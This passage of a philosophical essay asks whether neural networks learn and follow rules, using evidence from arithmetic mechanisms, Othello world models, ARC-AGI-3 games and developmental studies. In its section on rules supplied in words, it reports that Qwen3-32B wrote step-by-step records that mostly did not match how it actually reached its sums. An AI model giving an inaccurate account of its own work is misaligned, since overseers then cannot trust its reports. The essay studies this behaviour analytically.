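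A defender of the argument from images would expect an approximation like this, but a bag of heuristics may be closer to a rule than it sounds. A unit that responds to even totals is a rule of thumb by itself. Combined with units that track the remainder after division by 5 or 10, it could be part of a method like the one with the five dials, where no single dial reliably gives the answer.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a method in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of those four models. They asked it questions like "What month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Much of the adding happens in 28 units of a single layer. These form groups that track the total's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The model uses the same units for weekdays,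 hours and plain sums. Switching them off cut its accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units of that kind in the layer left it at 86%.

The researchers also copied part of the model's internal state from one problem to another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and when they copied it from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14. The state was different for 9 and 21, though both lead to September. Separate facts about months and weekdays could not explain these results. Once the mechanism has a number for August, Friday or 13:00, it processes them all the same way, which is much of what the symbolic view requires of a variable.

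Feucht and colleagues studied one step in one model, with fairly small numbers, so their findings are compatible with a bag of heuristics elsewhere in the network. They did not work out how the model converts the total into a month, the step where many of its mistakes arose. For example, it tended to fail on "twenty months after October". The researchers took the model's internal state from month questions it had answered wrongly and inserted it into plain addition problems. In 63% of these tests, the model output the correct total, such as 30 for the October question, so it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

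### Rules supplied in words

None of these sums is long, but the rule for addition applies to numbers of any length. Barman and colleagues trained several small models on numbers up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones. Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on numbers of up to twenty digits, got 76% of sums right within that range and none with one or two more digits. When the researchers gave it information about which column each digit belonged to, it got 92% right within the range, 73% with one or two more digits, and 34% with three or four more. This information helps a network line up the digits but doesn't specify how to carry.

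In another experiment, the models did not have to learn the rule, because the prompt stated it. The procedure keeps track of what remains of the two numbers, the carry and the part of the answer written so far:

1. Add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry.
2. Write the last digit of the total in front of the answer so far. The new carry is 1 if the total was 10 or more, and otherwise 0.
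3. Remove the last digit from both numbers and start again.
4. When nothing is left of either number, put any remaining carry in front of the answer.

For 95 + 17, the first step gives 12, so the model should write 2 and carry 1. The next gives 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so it should write 1 and carry 1. Putting the last carry in front gives 112.

The models had to write down where they were after every step and then give the sum. Each model was given 100 problems of each length. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best performer, fell from 90% with five digits to 39% with thirty-five. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%.

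Even the correct sums mostly didn't come from the procedure. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. (An appendix to the paper seems to put this number at zero, so the exact figure is doubtful.) Over all lengths, the model removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time. But its carry was right in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same digit, and the digit it added to the answer was right in only 14.2%. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero at every step and its record led to 100,000, but it gave the correct sum, 96,460, on the answer line.

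Qwen3-32B therefore added by some method other than the one it had written down. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, the post on the Notre Dame blog, cites Lewis Carroll's point that someone can accept any number of statements of a rule without following it. Oddly, the stated rule seems to have helped with long numbers. Without it, Qwen3-32B got only 26% of the 35-digit sums right when it answered directly, and 14% when it planned and carried out its own calculation.

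Barman and colleagues found a similar gap in word problems. In one, Janet has 16 eggs, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to give a general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and apply it to a problem about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It applied the formula correctly in 181 of those 191 with ordinary numbers, but in only 90 when the largest number had thirteen digits.

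All these models have publicly available weights and were well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. The Qwen3 models also ran with their thinking mode off, so they couldn't reason at length before answering. By late 2026, the strongest systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Some of these proofs have versions that passed a proof checker, a program that rejects a proof unless every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Networks can clearly produce long chains of exact steps, then, at least with help. If a system writes a faulty step, the checker can reject it and the system can try again, and the finished proof won't show the failed attempts. Some of the exactness may therefore come from the checker.

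### Rules for languages that nobody speaks

Addition is common in training data, so a model may have several ways of getting a sum right. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) invented rules that conflict with ordinary text. Critics use "stochastic parrot" for a system that only reproduces statistical patterns in language. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two versions of Qwen, with and without thinking, all of which were also behind the frontier.

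Each model wrote fifty stories under each of three instructions. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second added a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw", but still asked for an ordinary story. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. For GPT-4o, the median share of a story's letter pairs that were on the list was 0% under the first instruction, 0.2% under the second and 56.6% under the third. OLMo and Qwen with thinking showed the same pattern. Llama, which had only learned to continue text, used the rare pairs about as seldom under the third instruction as under the second.

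This shows that most of the models were not just repeating letters from the prompt. It is weaker evidence that they followed a rule of the new language, because a page of rare pairs in random order would also have scored well.

A translation task with an answer key is more demanding. In one invented language, the ending -qw marks the past tense, -jx the present and -kz the future. In another, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. A model that translates a sentence about the past from the first language into the second must change -qw to -jx, although -qw is also an ending in the second language. The task has about fifteen such requirements. All the models came closer to the answer key than random strings did, and Qwen with thinking sometimes matched it exactly. The researchers searched eight collections of training text and found almost nothing like these tasks, so the models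 probably hadn't memorised the answers.

In a harder version, the correct answer consisted of digits and punctuation marks that did not appear in the prompt. Qwen with thinking had a median similarity to the answer key of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models formed abstractions based on the meaning of the instructions. This is reasonable if the alternative is that models rely only on which letters and words tend to occur together. But a rule about tense shouldn't depend on which marks stand for the tenses, so it is surprising that unfamiliar marks made such a difference. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that the output can't show whether a model lacked the rule or had it but couldn't produce the required form.

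### A missing rule or limited execution

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, how she uses it when she may be tired or distracted. We apply the same distinction to arithmetic. According to the Notre Dame post, a nine-year-old passes if she can multiply four-digit numbers. We don't ask her to multiply a six-digit number by an eight-digit one, where adults would also make slips or lose patience. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model from 2024, got all the four-digit problems right and 69.2% of the longer ones. If slips on long problems don't show that people lack the rule, they don't show that networks lack it either.

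Slips also add up. If a learner gets each step right with probability *p*, and its slips are independent, then

chance of completing *n* steps without a slip = *p*ⁿ

A learner that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses similar reasoning to argue that language models fail on long versions of simple tasks because they make mistakes in execution, not because they can't reason. In its tests, models that were given all the knowledge and the plan they needed still made mistakes, and they became more likely to do so when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Thinking before answering reduced this effect.

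The formula gives a rough test for the sums in Barman and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3-32B got 90% right with five digits. If it slipped at a constant rate, it should get 0.9⁷, or 48%, right with thirty-five, and it got 39%. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama-3.1-70B, which got none right. So Qwen's answers look roughly like those of a learner that has a rule and sometimes slips, while Llama's don't. The rule can't have been the one in the prompt, though, because Qwen's written steps were mostly wrong.

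Barman and colleagues argue that a learner that has the rule should lose accuracy gradually as numbers get longer, and that a sudden collapse suggests it has learned something else. This is convincing for Qwen3-0.6B, whose score fell from 76% to 0% with one or two extra digits, because a constant rate of slips would hardly have lowered it. But they admit that the model may have had trouble representing longer numbers, which would be a different problem from not knowing how to add them.

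We could also test whether a learner does better with more time, paper or a chance to check its work. *LEAD* (2026) reports that language models stay accurate for longer when the task is split into smaller parts and the system checks a few steps ahead. This suggests that some of the failures are mistakes in carrying out the steps. However, someone who needs another person to divide up every long problem knows less than someone who can do it herself.

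Some failures on long tasks are not slips. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) analyses more than 3,100 attempts at tasks in four areas by models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, which newer models have since overtaken. Bad planning and forgetting accounted for most failures on the longer tasks. When a person forgets something, we usually count it as a failure of performance, but when she plans badly, she may not know how to do the task.

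### Looking inside

Inspecting how a network works can sometimes settle questions that its answers leave open. For thousands of training passes, Nanda and colleagues' network was forming a general method while its answers showed little sign of one. Llama-3.1-8B computed the right total but then gave the wrong month. Judging either network by its answers alone would have underestimated what it had learned.

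A model can also have a useful representation of a total without having a general method of adding. Barman and colleagues changed the training of another small Llama model to help it represent numbers. They could read the last digit of the total from the ordinary version's internal state only 12.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. The change raised this to 84.8%, but the model still failed on longer numbers.

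The Notre Dame post suggests that this kind of analysis could provide evidence of rule-following in both people and language models, but says it works only for fairly simple networks. Feucht and colleagues have since traced one step of addition in a language model that people use. Even a complete analysis would not answer Kripke's question.

What researchers find also depends on how they look. Networks learn to multiply on a clock face too, but their method long seemed to be a tangle that used every possible speed of dial. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an illusion, because researchers had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. On the five-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 2:

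1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2², 3 = 2³ (since 8 leaves a remainder of 3)

If we keep only remainders after division by 5, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so we can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 2⁵. The powers repeat after every four, so 2⁵ is the same as 2¹, which is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. When the researchers used a tool suited to multiplication, they found that the network did much the same thing, turning multiplication into addition by a method as orderly as the dials.

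Nikankin and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own work, because they sorted units by patterns that people can easily recognise. What looks like a bag of heuristics might therefore be part of a more general method. The same uncertainty applies to Qwen3-32B, which may have reached 96,460 by a general method that it never wrote down or by many rules of thumb.

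## Whether games, inventions and social roles can be learned from observation

Games and social roles are harder to learn by observation than sums, which have the same answer wherever someone writes them down. Pushing a rook, for example, can be a move during a game or tidying up after it. Whether a learner can pick up such rules by observing depends on what it observes. Researchers have given networks lists of moves, game screens, videos and the chance to play, and some of these help much more than others.

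### Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Every move must trap at least one enemy disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the player then flips the trapped discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only to predict the next move in records of Othello games. Each record listed only the squares where players had placed discs, in order. The model received each square's name as an arbitrary symbol, so its input did not specify which squares were neighbours or that discs had colours.

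After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened on the square C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

However, a high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence than it looks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a single-layer network learns to play legal moves about 95% of the time.

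*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, a Connect Four board with seven columns, each a thousand discs high. The players continue until the board is full. Someone who names columns at random without looking at the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns take so long to fill.

Li and colleagues therefore examined their network with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, which changes the set of legal moves. The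 network's predictions for the altered board averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves left out and illegal ones included, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had had no effect. On 1,000 positions that legal play can never produce, the corresponding figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

The network had never been trained on the impossible positions, but its predictions still followed the rule for trapping discs. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a learner can only group together things that look alike or occur together. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

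Other researchers are more cautious. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can suggest that a network has a sound model of a game when it doesn't. It cites two groups who trained networks on chess records and argued that the networks represent the game correctly. It also cites a study that found the Othello network's representation of the board to be fragmented.

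The Othello network's training also didn't show that players try to win, and a complete picture of the board wouldn't have shown it either. The training games consisted of random moves and the records didn't mention who had won, so this was a game without winners or losers, like the Ruritanian priest's chess.

### Moves that nobody makes

Chess records leave out most legal moves as well as all the illegal ones. White can legally walk her king to the middle of the board in the first few moves, as long as it never steps onto an attacked square, but this is so foolish that we wouldn't expect to find it in tournament records. We wouldn't find a king jumping three squares either. Someone who knows the rules accepts the walk and rejects the jump, while a learner that only tracks how often things happen has no reason to treat them differently. Similarly, trapping the enemy king with five knights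 promoted from pawns would count as checkmate, even though someone learning by watching games will probably never see it.

The most informative test for the dispute is whether a learner can separate what is forbidden from what is allowed but never happens, because frequency alone cannot distinguish them. Training a network to predict moves does little to teach it this distinction. Suppose experts choose a certain legal move once in every million opportunities. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.000001. A network that gives it a tenth of that probability raises its average error by only about 0.000002, whereas distinguishing the referee's whistle from the boy's reduced the same measure by 0.99. The network may still separate rare moves from illegal ones, but only if a general rule is a good way to predict the common moves.

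Vafa and colleagues came close to running this test on two of Li's networks. One had learned from the random games and the other from part of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. During each game, the researchers replaced some of the network's moves with other random legal moves. Without replacements, both networks always finished the game legally. When the researchers replaced 1% of the moves, the championship network finished only 66% of games legally, and when they replaced 10%, it finished 5%. The network trained on random games finished at least 97% of games legally at every replacement rate.

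An Othello game has about 60 moves, so if each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, roughly 45% of games contain at least one replaced move. The championship network went wrong in 34% of games, so a single odd but legal move was usually enough to cause an error. The network had learned which moves experts make in the positions they reach, but much less about which moves are legal in other positions.

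Its smaller training set may partly explain this. But Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern with networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A network that had seen only shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time. This fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other possible turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. Another network, trained on about ten times as many routes that varied with simulated traffic, did no better. A third, trained on random routes, was right at least 99% of the time under the same conditions. It also had the most training data, but the variety of the routes seems to have mattered more than their number.

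Even the networks trained on random play haven't been shown to distinguish illegal moves from legal moves that never occur. In random games every legal move eventually occurs, so the moves that never occur are exactly the illegal ones, and the network doesn't need to make the distinction. Li's version trained without C5 is a better case, because C5 is a legal opening that never occurred in its training games. That training would have pushed the network to give C5 almost no probability as a first move, as if it were illegal. The published error rate counts only whether the top prediction was legal, so it doesn't show whether the network treated C5 differently from illegal openings. Researchers could look for a difference inside the network, such as a sign that it represents a disc on C5 as trapping an enemy disc.

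### Learning by playing

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, but it had the rules. When it searched ahead, it used a simulator to determine which moves were legal and when the game was over. In 2019 Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described MuZero, which had to search ahead without a simulator. In each real position, MuZero received the board and a list of the legal moves, and at the end of the game it received the result. From this it learned to predict where a series of possible moves would lead. It matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi, and also learned 57 Atari video games from their screens and scores.

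AlphaZero excluded illegal moves at every step of its search, while MuZero excluded them only when choosing the move it was about to make. Illegal moves soon dropped out of the continuations MuZero predicted, simply because they never occurred in the games it learned from. These continuations could even run past checkmate, and its designers trained it to keep predicting the same result when they did. MuZero was one of the strongest chess programs of its time, but its planning did not distinguish a forbidden move from one that never happened. Winning at chess is therefore poor evidence that a learner has the concept of an illegal move.

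MuZero needed a huge number of games, whereas people can often work out an unfamiliar game in minutes. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a set of games that test whether AI systems can do this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games, in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

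The score for a level depends on how many actions the system takes. If a good human player needs 10 and the system needs 100, the system gets (10/100)², or 1%. At release, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September Astra had scored 99.9%, and that in one configuration it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By late November, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores above 97%.

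Memory accounts for some of this improvement. Astra's 99.9% came from a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves. When it could keep only the notes it chose to write, it scored 62.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 under that notes-only condition. An earlier model, GPT-5.6, tripled its score when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

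Researchers disagree about how much of the early difficulty came from perceiving the board. For *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers rewrote the logic of five of the games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had an official score of 0.4%, cleared all their levels without being told the rules. However, the new games were only roughly equivalent, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks perception was not the obstacle, because another model went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when given a specially designed setup that kept the grid in the same format. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies a different problem, "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model is right about what an action did but wrong about how the game works.

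Astra's notes, which give some idea of what it learned, use a shorthand it invented for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" is a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. Gary Marcus, who had used binary numbers to show that ordinary networks lack variables, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it was vindicating that a leading product builds symbolic models of its surroundings. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is. A connectionist could answer that a network learned to produce the symbols.

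Other systems write down the rules themselves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Its weights don't change while it plays. By Aizawa's standard, the files contain explicit rules, and the agent arrived at them by observing and acting. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's mechanism as a program and test it against what happened. They named their system Schema after Immanuel Kant's term for a rule that connects an abstract concept with perception.

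This is the best evidence so far that an artificial system can work out the rules behind an unfamiliar scene. But the models had already learned from vast amounts of text, and their instructions included "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Like the human players, they therefore began with the ideas of a game and of winning, which the Othello network never had.

The games also contain no forbidden moves of the kind found in chess. An invalid action leaves the game unchanged, much as pushing a wall leaves the wall where it was. A player can find this out with one attempt, so being able to act removes much of the difficulty of learning about moves that nobody makes. But in chess, a player can physically move a bishop like a rook, and an observer can detect the rule against it only from what the other player does next.

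### Learning from video

The argument from sensory images is about learners that watch, and the closest experiments use video. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulations of simple shapes moving and colliding. The networks predicted motion accurately within the range of speeds and sizes they had seen. Outside that range, they imitated the nearest training example, matching colour before shape. For example, if every blue object in training had been a square, a blue ball could turn into a square.

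The argument's defenders would expect this, but the networks were small and are now old. Better-looking video wouldn't settle the question either. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) argues that the usual measures can't show whether a model has learned what governs a scene. It cites a study in which a model's success at tasks depended far more on whether its video responded correctly to actions than on how accurate its pixels were.

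Learning a physical law also differs from learning the rules of a game, because objects can't break a physical law. No published study seems to have trained a network only on video of people playing a game and then tested whether it could tell illegal moves from rare ones.

### Tools and offices

In one note, Astra listed the locations of three controls, one that rotated a mechanism and two that changed the lengths of other mechanisms. The game's designers had avoided familiar symbols, so Astra presumably had to identify the controls by what they did. This is a modest success in learning about an invention by using it. But what an object does can differ from its purpose, since a corkscrew that breaks on first use is still meant for pulling corks.

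Adette Matan and Susan Carey tested this distinction with people in 2001. They described objects that one person had made for one purpose, such as making tea, and another person used for a different one, such as watering flowers. Adults and six-year-olds tended to classify the objects by their original purpose, while four-year-olds did so less reliably. Since the participants were told the maker's purpose, the study doesn't show that anyone could learn it by watching. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on a network trained only on images. Such a test would have to include broken tools and ornaments that look like tools.

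The Othello network is a very simple example of learning roles. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc therefore switches from "mine" to "yours" after a turn even if nothing happens to it. The network had learned to track a status that depends on context, although counting turns would nearly be enough to do this.

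Social roles are more complicated. In 2018 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues tested programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. In one kind of sentence, a physician hires a secretary because she has too many clients, and the program has to identify "she" as the physician. The programs did much better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the job. They had mixed up the role with the sort of person who usually fills it, but the test didn't cover what makes someone a physician.

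A more direct test would use the injured referee and the official in a tracksuit who takes over. A language model may well answer questions about them correctly, but its training text includes many descriptions of how referees and presidents get their positions. To isolate learning by observation, researchers would have to train a network on recordings without speech or text, then test whom it treats as the referee after the handover. No one appears to have done this.

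### Children who object

Children begin to connect conformity with approval before they can talk. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, showed 11-month-olds scenes in which others approved or disapproved of an individual. The infants' pupil responses indicated surprise when the others disapproved of someone who had conformed or approved of someone who had not. This surprise could reflect only an expectation about what people will do, like a network's prediction that play will stop after a whistle.

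Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published two studies of two- and three-year-olds in 2008. An adult taught each child a simple new game with a made-up name such as "daxing". A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake in the game. In a control condition, the puppet performed the same action in a context where it wasn't a mistake. Both age groups protested, criticised or tried to teach the puppet more often when it had made a mistake. The three-year-olds did so more explicitly, saying things like "It doesn't go like this!"

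The two conditions recreate, in an experiment, the example of someone moving a rook after the game. The puppet moved the same way in both, so the children couldn't have relied on its movement. Their response also went beyond surprise, since they tried to correct the puppet and didn't change their own idea of the game. However, speech was an important part of the procedure. The adult named the game and explained how to play, and words helped establish whether the puppet's action was part of the game.

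In 2011 Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello ran an experiment without the language about right and wrong. Three-year-olds watched an adult do something new with an object and then saw a puppet do something else with it. The children still protested if the adult had acted as though the action was familiar, but not if the adult seemed to be making it up on the spot. They needed neither instruction nor a show of teaching. This is good evidence that observation can be enough for a child to infer a particular norm. The experiment doesn't isolate sensory learning, because three-year-olds have already had years of conversation and correction.

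*The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* mentions three-year-olds who saw an adult use an object only once and then objected when it was used differently. One demonstration shows that an action is acceptable but gives no evidence that the alternatives are forbidden. These children seem to have treated what they hadn't seen as wrong, so they might also object to a legal chess move they hadn't seen, such as White moving her king up the board. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, between the ages of three and five children learn to distinguish rules about what people should do from rules about what they usually do. Watching alone may not teach them which unfamiliar moves are allowed, but another player can tell them.

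## Whether a network can be mistaken by a standard of its own

A chess player who announces checkmate and then takes it back has made a mistake by a standard she accepts. A calculator with a failing battery goes wrong only by the standard of its users. The third disagreement among the views on rule-governed concepts is over whether a neural network could ever be more like the player than the calculator. They disagree partly about what it takes to have a standard.

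### Correctness and obligation

If the girl at the chess club means checkmate by "checkmate", she uses the word correctly when the position is checkmate and incorrectly when it isn't. Hardly anyone disputes this, but philosophers disagree about whether she also *ought* to use the word correctly simply because of what it means.

Kripke thought so, which is one reason he refused to explain meaning by dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) sets out a short argument for the same conclusion that Boghossian gave in 1989:

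1. A speaker means green by "green".
2. So it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if, and only if, the thing is green.
3. So she ought to apply "green" to a thing if, and only if, the thing is green.

Step 3 is too demanding, because nobody could apply the word to every green thing. Daniel Whiting first proposed that she ought to apply it to a thing *only* if the thing is green. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi objected that this might not forbid anything. If a tomato is red, it follows that she has no duty to call it green, but not that she has a duty to refrain. Whiting then replaced "ought" with "may", so that she may call a thing green if, and only if, it is green. This rules out calling the tomato green without obliging her to apply the word to every green thing.

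Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that correctness implies any obligation. In their view, "correct" in step 2 only sorts uses of the word into two kinds, such as true and false. Someone who calls a red thing green has said something false, but whether she ought to have avoided saying it depends on something else, such as whether she wants to inform people. Similarly, rain gives you a reason to take a coat only if you want to stay dry. Whiting answers that a speaker who misapplies a word when nobody cares has still violated an obligation, though not a serious one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Boghossian among the critics of the obligation view by 2005.

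The critics seem right that step 2 does not give step 3 enough support. A street map that still shows a demolished bridge is incorrect, but it has not failed in any duty.

The example also shows why it is easier for a network to mean something on the weaker reading. If meaning carries obligations, a network that means something must be able to have obligations, and Brandom and Fenoglio would say that it lacks the necessary standing. On the weaker reading, meaning requires only conditions of correctness, so the network needs a state that is correct of some things and incorrect of others, but it doesn't have to have or recognise any obligations.

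This helps more with the word "checkmate" than with playing chess. A player who moves a bishop like a rook breaks the rules, whatever we decide about meaning. Even the weaker reading requires that the network be able to make mistakes, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

### A striped shirt in the stands

Suppose a sports broadcaster wants its cameras to follow the referees at ice hockey games, where referees wear black and white stripes. Its engineers train a network to label pictures of people "referee" or "not referee". The training pictures include 120 fans in striped shirts, and hurried workers labeled 90 of them "referee". After training, the network labels a new picture of a fan in a striped shirt "referee". Whether this is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge the label.

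One candidate is the training objective, which rewards agreement with the labels. Suppose the engineers measure error by −log₂ *p*, as with the two whistles at the football match. If the network can't tell which fans the workers mislabelled, it does best by giving each of them a 75% probability of being labelled "referee". Its average error on the fans is then much lower than that of a network that is 99% sure, rightly, that they aren't referees:

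75% "referee": −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) ≈ 0.81
1% "referee": −(0.75 × log₂ 0.01 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.99) ≈ 4.99

The new fan's label is correct by this standard, and a network that didn't rely on the shirt would have done worse.

Ruth Millikan instead defines a mechanism's function by what it did in the past that explains why it still exists. A frog sometimes shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. We can say that it has misrepresented the dirt as a fly, because the mechanism survived in the frog's ancestors by catching flies. Failing to catch a fly doesn't change that history, so the mechanism keeps its function.

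Whether the network is mistaken about the fan depends on which part of its history we consider. Training kept the weights that matched the labels, including the wrong labels, so by that standard the network did its job when it labelled the fan "referee". But Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that language models undergo a second kind of selection, because people keep the ones with useful abilities. If the broadcaster's engineers likewise trained twenty versions of their network and kept the one whose cameras followed referees best, then this version is in use because it finds referees, and labelling the fan "referee" is a mistake.

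The designers' purpose leads to the same conclusion more directly, since they wanted the network to find referees. But a clothing shop could have trained an identical network to find people in striped shirts and named the category "referee" as a joke. Judged by the shop's purpose, the network would be right about the fan.

The last standard is the language of the people who read the label. In English, it is false to call the fan a "referee" because no league appointed him. The label would be false even coming from the shop's network, if the reader hadn't heard the joke.

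The label is a mistake by the standards of the designers' purpose and the users' language, but people bring both standards to the network. A selected function is a better candidate for a standard of the network's own, because the frog can miss even though nobody designed it or interprets its tongue movements.

### Referee, or referee or striped fan

Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem casts doubt on any such claim that a network is mistaken. We assumed that the network's state means *referee* and that the fan set it off wrongly. But perhaps the state means *referee or striped fan*, in which case it was right both times. We could redescribe any error as a correct response by adding its cause to the state's meaning.

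Fodor's own solution was that horses activate the symbol for zebra only because zebras do, and not the other way round. For the network, the question is whether fans activate the state only because referees do. If the network responds only to stripes, neither response depends on the other, because any change that stopped it responding to striped fans would also stop it responding to referees in stripes. Fodor's test would then suggest that the state means something like *striped shirt*. A network that also used the whistle, the position on the ice and how players behave around someone might pass the test for *referee*. Engineers could check by showing it an official who has taken over in a tracksuit.

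Fodor thought that Millikan's theory didn't escape the problem. In a frog's natural surroundings, most small dark moving things are flies, so a mechanism for catching small dark moving things would have kept its ancestors alive as well as one for catching flies. Millikan can answer that only the flies fed them. The broadcaster can say something similar, because following a fan to the hot dog stand never helped its coverage. But this answer isn't available for selection by labels, because training rewarded the network exactly as much for detecting a fan labelled "referee" as for detecting a referee.

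The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the problem of error has little to do with whether meaning carries obligations. A theory that leaves no room for error fails even if meaning carries none.

### The case that model outputs mean nothing

Language models might seem to get a standard for free, since they print words that already have meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny it. Hattiangadi rejects the idea that meaning carries obligations, so this attack doesn't depend on the stronger reading. The argument runs as follows:

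1. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a baseball bat, as everyone else can see. Her listeners' interpretation would make her statement true, but most people would judge it false. So her intention at least partly determines what "bat" meant.
2. The same is true of all words, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. A speaker has to latch on to the conventions of one of them. She can do this without thinking about conventions, provided that her thought about the animal is what leads her to say "bat".
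3. Language models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. They learn to predict the next token, a short piece of text, and the same design could process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish.
4. So their outputs have no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like a sentence. A reader who treats the trail as if a competent speaker had written it gives it what they call ersatz meaning, which can be useful. If someone asks a chatbot which mammals fly and it prints that a bat does, the reader will naturally think of the animal and may learn something. On their reasoning, the label "referee" isn't strictly false of the fan either, and only the staff who believe it are mistaken.

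The third step is the weakest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it by saying that the letters of "bat" get the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning is intended. That is true when text first enters the network. But Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a transformer then repeatedly replaces each word's vector with one that reflects the words around it, so "bat" near "cave" ends up with a different vector from "bat" near "pitcher". If the vector for "bat" near "cave" explains why the model goes on to mention wings, it plays part of the role that Sita's thought plays for her.

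They also say that any set of vectors can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. This is close to the argument of Kripke's sceptic, who would say the same about Sita's neurons. Their better point is that training on text gives a model information only about text, so it gives the model nothing that connects its vectors to bats.

### Meaning at second hand

Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that words can refer without any such information. In Koch's example, Martha has spent years in an isolated community and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who says that Obama was not born in the United States. Her only belief about Obama is false, but it is still about him, and she can go on to ask who he is. On Kripke's theory of names, which is separate from his work on rules, she refers to Obama because a chain of speakers connects her to him.

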